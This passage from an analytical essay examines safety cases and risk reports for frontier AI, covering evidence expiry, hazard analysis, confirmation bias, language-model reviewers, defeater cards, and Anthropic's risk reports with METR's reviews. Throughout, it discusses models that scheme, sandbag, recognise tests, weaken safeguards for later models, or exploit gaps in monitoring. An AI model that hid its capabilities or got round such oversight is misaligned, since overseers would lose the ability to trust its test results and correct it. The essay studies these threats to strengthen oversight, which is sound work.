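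Comparing each version only with the previous one can let small declines accumulate, even without an opponent. If each update may be 5% worse than the last and still pass, ten updates could leave the system about 63% worse than the one originally assessed. Comparing every version with the original would prevent this. A scheming model creates a further difficulty, because a developer would see unchanged benchmark scores both after a safe update and from a model that has become better at concealment.

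Live indicators have the same limitation, since an agent waiting for a good opportunity may not set off any alarms. The company therefore needs some conditions that end the safety case even if there is no sign of misbehaviour, such as a fixed date or a change of model. A rise in measured capability could be another, though the agent could hide such a rise by sandbagging.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes conditions of this kind for certificates issued by outside auditors. Each certificate would name the model version, safety configuration and deployment route it depends on, and define what counts as a material change. After such a change, assurance would automatically lapse or drop to a lower level. Robot-Corp's configuration condition is similar. Company policies can be much vaguer. One framework examined in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) lets the developer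 update its safety cases "if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". The assessors asked what would make an update necessary, and scored the developer's monitoring of its safeguards at 23%.

Google sets alert thresholds below its critical capability levels to allow for growth in capabilities between tests, according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. If a model stays under the alert threshold, Google assumes that models developed before the next round of testing will stay below the critical level. The reviewed inability case therefore depends on a forecast that capabilities will not rise from below the alert threshold to the critical level between two rounds, and that forecast should have its own claim and evidence.

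Replacing a model need not invalidate all the evidence in a safety case. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes a register that records each item of evidence with its expiry date, the exact configuration tested and the components it depends on. A change then cancels only the evidence that depends on the changed part. Srivastava illustrates the method with an invented refund agent and does not claim to have validated it. In the example, a check on the company's server rejects refunds over a limit, whatever the model writes.

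Because the check works outside the model, tests of whether it compares two numbers correctly remain valid after the model is upgraded. But evidence that a red team could not get round the check depends on the red team having been about as skilled as the agent, so a more capable agent can make that evidence obsolete even if nobody has changed the server. A register for control cases would have to list the opponent's assumed skill as a dependency.

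GSN can also accommodate deferred and perishable evidence, with some additions. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) marks goals that await evidence or need monitoring in operation. When the system changes, engineers reopen the marked goals and use a recorded estimate of the effort new evidence would take. Software can rerun the simple checks, while people handle the complex ones. The basic notation's lack of dates and triggers is therefore a fault that can be repaired.

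Some threats span more than one model version. The DeepMind reviewers describe "precursor pathways", in which a model already in use weakens a company's safeguards and a later model exploits the weakness. The first model might do this deliberately, or staff might come to rely on it too much. A developer that renews its case by testing only the new model would miss this, because the damage is in the existing safeguards. Robot-Corp's assurance-integrity branch addresses part of the problem, but only for one agent. *Accountable partial understanding* recommends that arguments about agents keep track of delegated authority, AI-generated evidence, and changed assumptions. A reviewer could check that history for damage left by an earlier model.

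### What safety engineers find missing

Feakins and colleagues published their appraisal in conference proceedings in July 2026. Much of it examines whether AI safety cases can rely on the method's reputation in other industries. Papers on AI safety cases recommend the method partly because nuclear, aviation and other industries use it. Feakins and colleagues reply that this reason applies to AI only if developers also adopt those industries' techniques. They argue that developers who use the name without the engineering should call the result something else.

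The most important of these techniques is hazard analysis, in which engineers identify what could cause harm before arguing that they have dealt with it. They try to eliminate each hazard, reduce the likelihood or severity of those they cannot eliminate, and record who accepts the remaining risk. Feakins and colleagues find that AI safety cases tend to start with catastrophic capabilities instead, which leaves the status of lesser harms unclear. They ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when it could cause billions of dollars of damage, and who would decide.

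Experience in aviation supports their emphasis. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that the system met its safety requirements. Investigators have traced the failures to the requirements themselves or to earlier steps such as hazard analysis. In the 737 MAX crashes, for example, the designers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. But Bloomfield and Rushby also explain that this work is difficult for AI developers because a general-purpose model has no single environment in which to look for hazards, so the companies that build applications have to do much of the analysis. Robot-Corp could examine what faulty code would do to a robot beside a factory worker, but DeepMind's claim about "deployment Y" did not specify a workplace to examine.

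Feakins and colleagues want through-life evidence that includes choices about training data and the company's management. They object to separate safety cases for stages such as pretraining, because decisions at one stage affect the others. They also reject the suggestion that arguments about organisational culture matter only for less capable systems, and argue that more capable systems may need safer organisations around them. These criticisms apply to the published safety cases, not to GSN or CAE, because authors can give training decisions their own branch in either notation.

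Their treatment of extreme risks is less satisfactory. If human extinction counts as an infinite harm, even a tiny chance of it is an infinite risk. Feakins and colleagues suggest that the British principle of reducing risk "as low as reasonably practicable" eases this difficulty. It lets the person responsible stop when further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. But no finite cost is out of proportion to an infinite harm, so someone still has to set a tolerable probability of catastrophe, as Buhl and colleagues did in their example.

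Feakins and colleagues also object to the risk cases that Clymer and colleagues recommended, noting that the Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected the idea and that the proponents of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. This history is a reason for caution, but it does not show that a second document arguing that a system is dangerous would fail in AI. An independent team given that task might find an attack that the safety case's author overlooked. A counter-case would give the team the same task while keeping its objections with the diagram.

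Their GSN example follows two hazardous events from development until after deployment: the system's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's aims while pursuing others. Its evidence comes from published research on topics such as filtering training data, automated auditing and monitoring for deception, so the example illustrates a structure and does not assess a particular model.

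The diagram requires the developer to address more of the system's life than most AI sketches do. But it treats deceptive alignment as a separate hazard, although a deceptive model could also spoil the evidence in the weapons branch by hiding its capabilities. The two parallel branches do not show that if the argument against deception fails, even thorough test results elsewhere may lose their value. The diagram could include a claim that the model was not sandbagging under each result that depends on it, or challenge all of those results with one shared defeater.

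### The BIG argument

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), from researchers at the University of York, offers a broader structure described as balanced, integrated and grounded. "Balanced" means weighing safety against other values, such as fairness and human autonomy. "Integrated" means connecting technical claims to social and engineering ones, and "grounded" means keeping established practices such as hazard-based requirements. Habli also co-wrote the Feakins paper, so the two works represent one school of thought rather than independent confirmation.

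The BIG argument uses GSN's modular features to join four arguments:

- The ethics argument explains how the people affected, or their representatives, accepted the trade-offs between safety and other values.
- The system safety argument covers the hazards of the whole system and controls such as redundancy, monitoring and human oversight.
- The purpose-specific model argument covers models trained for one task, including their data and performance requirements.
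- The general-purpose model argument covers dangerous capabilities, guardrails, evaluations and red teaming.

For a coding agent, results about the model's abilities would go in the general-purpose argument, while permissions, monitors and reviewers would go in the system safety argument. This separation has a clear advantage over DeepMind's scheming case, where a claim about the model depended on oversight that the case did not describe. The ethics argument would also add questions that control sketches tend to omit, such as how closely a company may watch its staff to detect an agent influencing them.

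The structure was not designed around an opponent inside the system, however. In a footnote about biological weapons, Habli and colleagues argue that a general-purpose model cannot cause harm on its own, because harm also requires a person with hostile intent and the necessary resources. That is reasonable for misuse, but in a control case the author has to assume that the model itself has the hostile intent and looks for resources through its tools and permissions. The controls in the system safety argument would then need evidence from adversarial tests, and the author would have to carry over an upper limit on the agent's skill from the general-purpose argument. GSN modules can be used to do this, but the author has to know that the controls depend on the limit.

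### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, objects that people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) compares her criticism with Haddon-Cave's findings on the Nimrod, whose safety case he called "a lamentable job from start to finish". A participant in a 2014 discussion among safety engineers summarised a further concern of hers, that regulators then adopt the same mindset as the people making the safety case when they ought to act as adversaries.

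Others in the profession disagreed. Ladkin (2014), in the mailing-list thread *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs did not suffer from the bias "in spades" if it was such a problem. A contributor to the same list, in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, knew of companies that presented the same arguments for the same equipment under both kinds of regulation, and saw no systematic bias under safety-case regimes. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms for resting on false premises, such as that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but they accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research showing that producing a case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible.

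Ladkin's question is a fair challenge to anyone who blames safety cases alone, but it does not show that safety-case authors are unbiased, since both kinds of regulation could have the same problem. The replies also rest on experience with equipment that does not try to influence its assessors. If an author hopes that an agent will fail a sabotage test, and the agent has a reason to fail it, both would be content with a low score and nobody involved would have a motive to investigate it.

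The notations contribute slightly to the bias. Their basic layout puts the desired conclusion at the top and leaves spaces underneath for support, so an author looks for supporting material. Defeaters and GSN's dialectic extension add spaces for objections, but someone still has to be willing to fill them. Leveson's remedy is to have reviewers try to show that the system is unsafe, as DeepMind's reviewers did. This also suits control arguments, whose authors already need a red team to take the agent's side.

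### Risk reports as an alternative

In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposes that companies publish risk reports instead of safety cases. A risk report would gather all the significant evidence about a company's present and near-future catastrophic risk. It would include incidents, broken commitments, interviews with employees and places where the evidence is too thin to rule out a danger. Outside experts without a financial interest would review the report and anything the company had removed from the public version. The report need not reach a conclusion about the level of risk.

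Greenblatt doubts that companies will write safety cases that hold up against the risks that worry him most. He also expects that writing them would harm researchers' thinking, because it asks them to argue that a model is safe. The pressure to argue this would be worse if everyone knew that the company would go ahead anyway, since a weak case would embarrass the company without stopping it. He concedes that companies could play down their concerns in a risk report too, but thinks asking for the best arguments on both sides would at least help.

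Feakins and colleagues regard this as a criticism of badly made safety cases. They think a proper case includes evidence about risk gathered throughout development, so it should already contain much of what Greenblatt wants. This answers his concern about missing evidence better than his concern about incentives. A company could appear to follow good engineering practice and still choose a favourable test or ignore an unfavourable conclusion, and neither GSN nor CAE can prevent this.

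Greenblatt himself considers an objection about the burden of proof. A safety case requires the developer to give a good reason for proceeding. With a risk report, a company might proceed because nobody had found compelling evidence of danger, even though the company could have hidden such evidence or chosen not to look for it. Greenblatt agrees that the burden should fall on developers, but doubts that a poor safety case would alarm anyone enough to make them act. He thinks companies should say when they can no longer argue convincingly for safety, and suggests that they might include a safety case in the risk report for others to criticise.

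Models may sandbag, or hide their abilities, which strengthens the case for keeping the burden of proof on developers. A sandbagging model produces little evidence of danger, so a report that found no such evidence would be least reliable when the model was most deceptive. Greenblatt notes that outsiders know too little about how companies train their models to rule out strong sandbagging with much confidence. In a safety case, that uncertainty is an unresolved defeater and counts against deployment, though whether it stops deployment depends on who has the authority to refuse.

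## What experiments, surveys and company reports show about the notations in use

Few published experiments have given one group a flawed safety case as a diagram and another group the same case as prose, then counted the flaws each group found. Such experiments could settle part of the dispute over GSN and CAE. Most of the evidence comes instead from interviews, trials in neighbouring fields and people demonstrating their own methods.

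### Diagrams, prose and comprehension

Hobbs ran one of the few experiments on the notations themselves, testing whether the choice of notation influences the structure of a safety argument. The experiment is relevant to how people write cases, but it doesn't show whether readers understand a diagram better than prose or find more of the faults in it.

The closest evidence on how notation affects readers comes from studies of security models and software requirements. Volden-Freberg and Erdogan (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Comprehensibility of Graphical Security Risk Models*, gave one group threat models with graphical notes about risk and another group the same models with written notes. The two groups understood the models equally well, but the group with graphical notes spent 23% less time on each task. Staron, Burden and Heldal tested 87 students in Italy and Sweden and found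 that adding diagrams to a requirements document improved comprehension without slowing readers down.

Neither experiment shows that a diagram can replace prose. In the first, the graphics saved time but did not improve understanding, and in the second, the diagrams supplemented a written document. Both experiments measured how well people understood the material they were given, whereas a reviewer of a control case has to notice what is missing.

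Practitioners mostly like the notations. Of the 19 people interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, 17 had used a structured notation such as GSN, 13 had written narrative reports, and 11 had done both. Many said that notations helped them and their colleagues organise information. Four were critical, and one complained that syntax details distracted people from the essential parts of the argument. These are opinions about usefulness, and people who have spent years using a notation may not be the best judges of it.

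### Language models as reviewers

A safety case for air traffic control can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, so handing some of the review to a language model is attractive. *LLMs as Judges* tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash on four human-written GSN cases, including one for an infusion pump and one for part of a self-driving car. The researchers converted the diagrams into structured text and asked the models for reviews at each stage of the GSN standard's procedure, from understanding the argument to looking for defeaters. Three prompt styles and five repetitions produced 960 reviews.

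Because no public answer key lists the real faults in such cases, one of the researchers rated all 960 reviews for informativeness, coherence and usefulness, on a scale from 1 (best) to 5, using guidelines agreed with a colleague. DeepSeek-R1 did best, averaging 1.95 when the prompt included step-by-step instructions and a worked example. GPT-4o did worst, averaging 3.59 with a bare prompt.

The models were better at checking form than at criticising the argument. With step-by-step instructions but no example, DeepSeek-R1 scored 1.55 for usefulness on form and 2.7 on defeaters, where lower scores are better. Adding the example brought its defeater reviews close to a perfect score for informativeness, at 1.1, but their usefulness score worsened to 3.

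Some of the objections were good, such as DeepSeek-R1's objection that two goals in the self-driving case relied on the same testing logs, which might not cover both. But all four models also made things up or missed obvious faults. In the infusion-pump case, two goals had the same label but only one was supported, and Gemini reported both as unsupported. The models consistently found at least half of the duplicated labels but could not reliably find them all.

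The models also disagreed about which cases were good. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Nine of the 12 values were below zero, and the highest was 0.15. A company that used one of these models to grade its safety case could get a different grade from another.

All four models came out between May 2024 and May 2025, and current models probably make fewer of these mistakes. But even with better models, there would still be no set of correct answers to score them against. A stronger test would plant known faults in a sound safety case and count how many each reviewer finds. The robotics company tests its code monitor this way.

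*LLMs as Judges* describes three studies from 2024 that used OpenAI's GPT models to find defeaters. Two used eliminative argumentation, and the third, *CoDefeater*, did not depend on a particular notation. These studies also judged the output by qualities such as usefulness and reasonableness, so they do not show whether a model finds the defeaters that would change a decision. Graydon and Lehman reviewed the wider literature in 2025 and concluded that nobody could yet say whether language models can do this kind of assurance work.

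Companies may also use models to write the cases. In *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026) trained a program to tell human-written cases from generated ones, and it scored about 0.94 out of 1. They concluded that GPT-4o reproduces the content of human cases better than their structure. It recovered 75% to 99% of the elements, but its links between them scored 0.18 on one set of cases and 0.50 on another.

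The finding about content is weaker than it looks. Ikhwantri and Marijan define the matching of elements without a minimum similarity, so a generated case with enough boxes would score well whatever the boxes contained. The comparison also relies on only seven human-written GSN cases, and GPT-4o added the links in a separate step because the original data had none. The program can flag a case as probably machine-written, which is a reason to check its links carefully, but it does not assess whether the argument is good.

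### A panel of simulated experts

In a Delphi study, experts estimate a probability separately, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* proposes using language models as the experts, to estimate confidence in a case's lowest claims, which rest directly on evidence. Stephen Barrett and his colleagues built a panel from 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and gave them 40 roles, such as macroeconomist and policy analyst. The panel answered for up to five rounds and stopped early if the standard deviation of its estimates fell below 10 percentage points. In the final figure, the researchers gave more weight to panellists whose answers varied less between rounds.

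The team first tried the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all with known answers and all posted after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the site's forecasters, meaning its probabilities more closely matched how often events happened. Its estimates were also less extreme.

Someone assessing a safety case needs to know which claims are weak, and good calibration alone does not show this. If 40 of the 100 events happened, a forecaster who answered 40% every time would be perfectly calibrated but could not tell a likely event from an unlikely one. Disagreement among the panel's members may help identify weak claims, since the panel tended to be wrong more often when they disagreed, but this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053).

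Barrett's team then ran the panel on the eight defeaters in the cyber template, not on the lowest claims. The panel gave seven of the defeaters a 62% to 73% chance each of being correct. It gave a 19% chance to the eighth, that a model might scheme and resist the extra training meant to reveal its abilities. The confidence figures in the team's example about withdrawing a dangerous AI function came from values assumed for illustration.

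Ten repetitions gave similar results, with standard deviations of 4 to 7 points, and the team counts this consistency in the method's favour. But 50 copies of one model are likely to share the same mistakes, whatever roles they play, so their agreement shows that the method is repeatable but not that its estimates are right. The seven higher estimates are also too close together to rank the doubts with much confidence. The low figure for scheming is the most awkward result for a control case, because the company would be asking one AI how likely it is that another is deceiving people, and would need some independent reason to believe the answer.

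### Which doubt to investigate first

Assurance 2.0 requires a team to deal with every defeater, but a team with limited time has to start somewhere. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* recommends starting with defeaters that threaten the logic of the argument, followed by those that would force the widest changes to the system or the case. The team ranks the rest by a score:

priority = (w₁ × probability + w₂ × impact) / (w₃ × effort)

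Here, probability is the chance that the defeater is correct, impact is how much refuting it would raise confidence in the top claim, and effort is the work needed to resolve it. Each is a number from 0 to 1, and the team chooses the weights. The worked example compares two defeaters, using equal weights. The first, that new kinds of cyberattack may go unnoticed for weeks, has a probability of 0.75, an impact of 0.08 and an effort of 0.6, so it scores 1.38. The second, that commercial pressure may stop managers from shutting the system down, has values of 0.65, 0.03 and 0.8, so it scores 0.85. The team would therefore investigate the undetected attacks first.

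The example arguably breaks the method's first rule. The doubt about managers challenges a side-warrant, and therefore the argument's logic, so it could have gone first, before anyone calculated a score.

Adding probability to impact also gives odd results. Suppose one doubt is 80% likely to be correct but has an impact of only 0.01, while another is 20% likely and has an impact of 0.50. If each takes an effort of 0.5, the first scores 1.62 and the second 1.40, so the team would start with the doubt that has little impact. Multiplying probability by impact would instead rank the second doubt higher, at 0.10 against 0.008. This matters for control because many of the worst doubts are ones people consider unlikely. Barrett's team acknowledges that the weights strongly affect the ranking and advises trying several sets. It also limits the score to defeaters that are independent of one another,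 which excludes far-reaching doubts such as sandbagging.

### What a defeater card records

*Defeater Cards* proposes a standard form for documenting a defeater. To design it, Usman Gohar and colleagues at Iowa State University surveyed 46 papers and derived 16 criteria, such as recording how the defeater was discovered and how reliable the proposed remedy is. Because little has been written on the subject, they also borrowed from neighbouring fields, including the documentation of AI models.

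A card opens with identifying details and then asks what, why, who, when, where and how. For the doubt about the robotics company's planted faults, it might contain the following:

| Part of the card | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifying details | Defeater 1, version 1; concerns evidence; open |
| What | The planted faults were easier to detect than faults the agent would write. This challenges side-warrant 3, beneath the claim that the monitor flags all harmful code. A reviewer raised it after reading the trial report. |
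| Why | The monitor's score may not apply to subtler faults. The doubt assumes that the agent can hide a fault better than the staff who planted them. Severity is high because the claim has no other evidence. |
| Who | One reviewer with a background in software security; no automated tools |
| When | Applies throughout use. Reassess after any change to the agent or the monitor. |
| Where | The monitoring program, for all code that the agent submits |
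| How | A separate team writes harder faults, with AI assistance, and the company repeats the trial. That team may still be less skilled than the agent. The remaining risk is a kind of fault that nobody thought to plant. |

The diagram contains only the first sentence of the "what" entry. The rest, particularly the instruction to reassess, would help a reviewer who joined the project a year later. However, the form has no field for how skilled an opponent the remedy assumes, or for whether the agent could learn of the weakness. It does have a field for how often a defeater occurs, which is useful for a faulty sensor but misleading for an agent that can choose when to act. The company should also prevent the agent from reading the cards, since together they would describe the weak points in oversight of the agent.

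Gohar and colleagues tried the form on a drone's system for avoiding other aircraft and on a molecular program, which encodes its logic in molecules. They published 12 more cards covering seven systems. Filling in the cards forced them to be specific, and they noticed that several published defeaters amounted to little more than "Unless it doesn't work". The drone card exposed an assumption that combining sensors makes detection more reliable. Badly calibrated sensors can instead reinforce one another's errors.

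The cards have not yet been tested in a user study, so the evidence comes from their designers' own use of them. Nobody has measured whether cards help other teams find more defeaters or help reviewers make better decisions. In the drone example, the paper's discussion attaches the defeater to claim G1.2, but the card lists the claim as C3.2. Keeping records outside the diagram makes such mismatches easy, as the two inconsistent lists in the Robot-Corp case also showed.

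### The form of a company risk report

Anthropic publishes risk reports, which resemble the alternative to safety cases that Greenblatt proposed. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company's policy calls for a report every three to six months, covering threat models, evidence, safeguards and reviews of past decisions.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a long section on misalignment organised around eight numbered claims, some with numbered subclaims. Its headings do not include GSN, CAE or a list of defeaters, but most of the claims have recognisable counterparts in a safety case. In these claims, "pervasive" misalignment affects a model's behaviour generally, while "context-dependent" misalignment appears only in some circumstances.

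| Claim, shortened | Counterpart in a safety case |
|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Inability argument |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Mainly trustworthiness argument |
| 3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Trustworthiness argument |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low | Mainly trustworthiness argument |
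| 5. Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Control argument |
| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment | Control argument |
| 7. The threat modelling is sufficient | Side-warrant that the list of threats is complete |
| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | A separate branch |

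Making completeness a separate claim is a strength, because many of the published sketches put this assumption in a side-claim without evidence. As a control case, the argument is weakest where a model is misaligned throughout and nobody knows it, which is the situation a control argument is meant to cover. Anthropic thinks its safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe in that situation. For this worst case, the report therefore relies heavily on the third claim, that such a model very probably does not exist.

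Four subclaims support the third claim, citing experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training these models received, and tests of their alignment. Two of them call hidden misalignment "unlikely" and two only "somewhat unlikely", yet together they support "very unlikely". The inference can be sound if the four are independent, which a CAE author would have to defend in a side-warrant.

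### How the reports state remaining doubt

Anthropic groups its doubts about the misalignment argument under four headings in a section on limitations. Models may have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes. Their abilities or tendencies may change suddenly with scale. They may recognise tests more often than the company thinks. Context-dependent misalignment may also be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

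The first and last of these correspond closely to claims 1 and 4, but the doubt about models recognising tests applies much more widely. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic accepts this could weaken behavioural tests as evidence of alignment. The company adds that models may understand their monitoring better than researchers believe, which would reduce confidence that they cannot exploit gaps in it. Models might also underperform on tests of dangerous abilities. These doubts threaten the trustworthiness, control and inability claims together. Readers of the limitations section have to work that out, whereas defeaters attached to each claim would show it directly.

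Anthropic expresses its overall conclusion in words. Its February 2026 sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 rated the risk "very low but not negligible", according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Drops Claude Risk Report Days After Its AI Safety Chief Resigns*, the report maps pathways to harm, such as hidden backdoors in code, and does not rule out rare failures triggered by context. In August the company raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", as the Japanese technology site ITmedia reported in *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. Readers can see from the new wording that the company now rates the risk higher, but not how much higher or which claim lost support. Under Assurance 2.0, the company would have to judge each remaining doubt separately.

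The August report also includes a review by Claude of the risk assessment, which itself covers Claude models. Such a review may catch errors, but it isn't independent evidence, and under Robot-Corp's rule for AI-produced material it would not count without a separate check.

### What outside reviewers could check

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* cites an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of inadvertent launch. Someone involved said the reviewers found it partly because they had no strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe. But reviewers can only examine what a company shows them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed parts of Anthropic's August report with very different levels of access.

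For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". They could judge whether the conclusions followed from the evidence as Anthropic described it, but could not check that description against the underlying data. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, and when a company has a right of veto, the public sees only the reviews it allows. In this case Anthropic made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

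Anthropic gave METR a private version of its risk report and extensive unpublished data for the section on automated AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This disagreement concerns one claim and does not change the overall conclusion, so a single verdict on the report would have hidden it. Similarly, thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarised METR's response as questioning the report's methodology while affirming that the risk is low.

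METR had greater access, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

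METR's table lists the kinds of evidence that are missing. A GSN or CAE diagram could also keep each redacted item in place as an empty, labelled box. Readers still could not judge the evidence, but they could see which claims depended on it and how much of the argument they were taking on trust.
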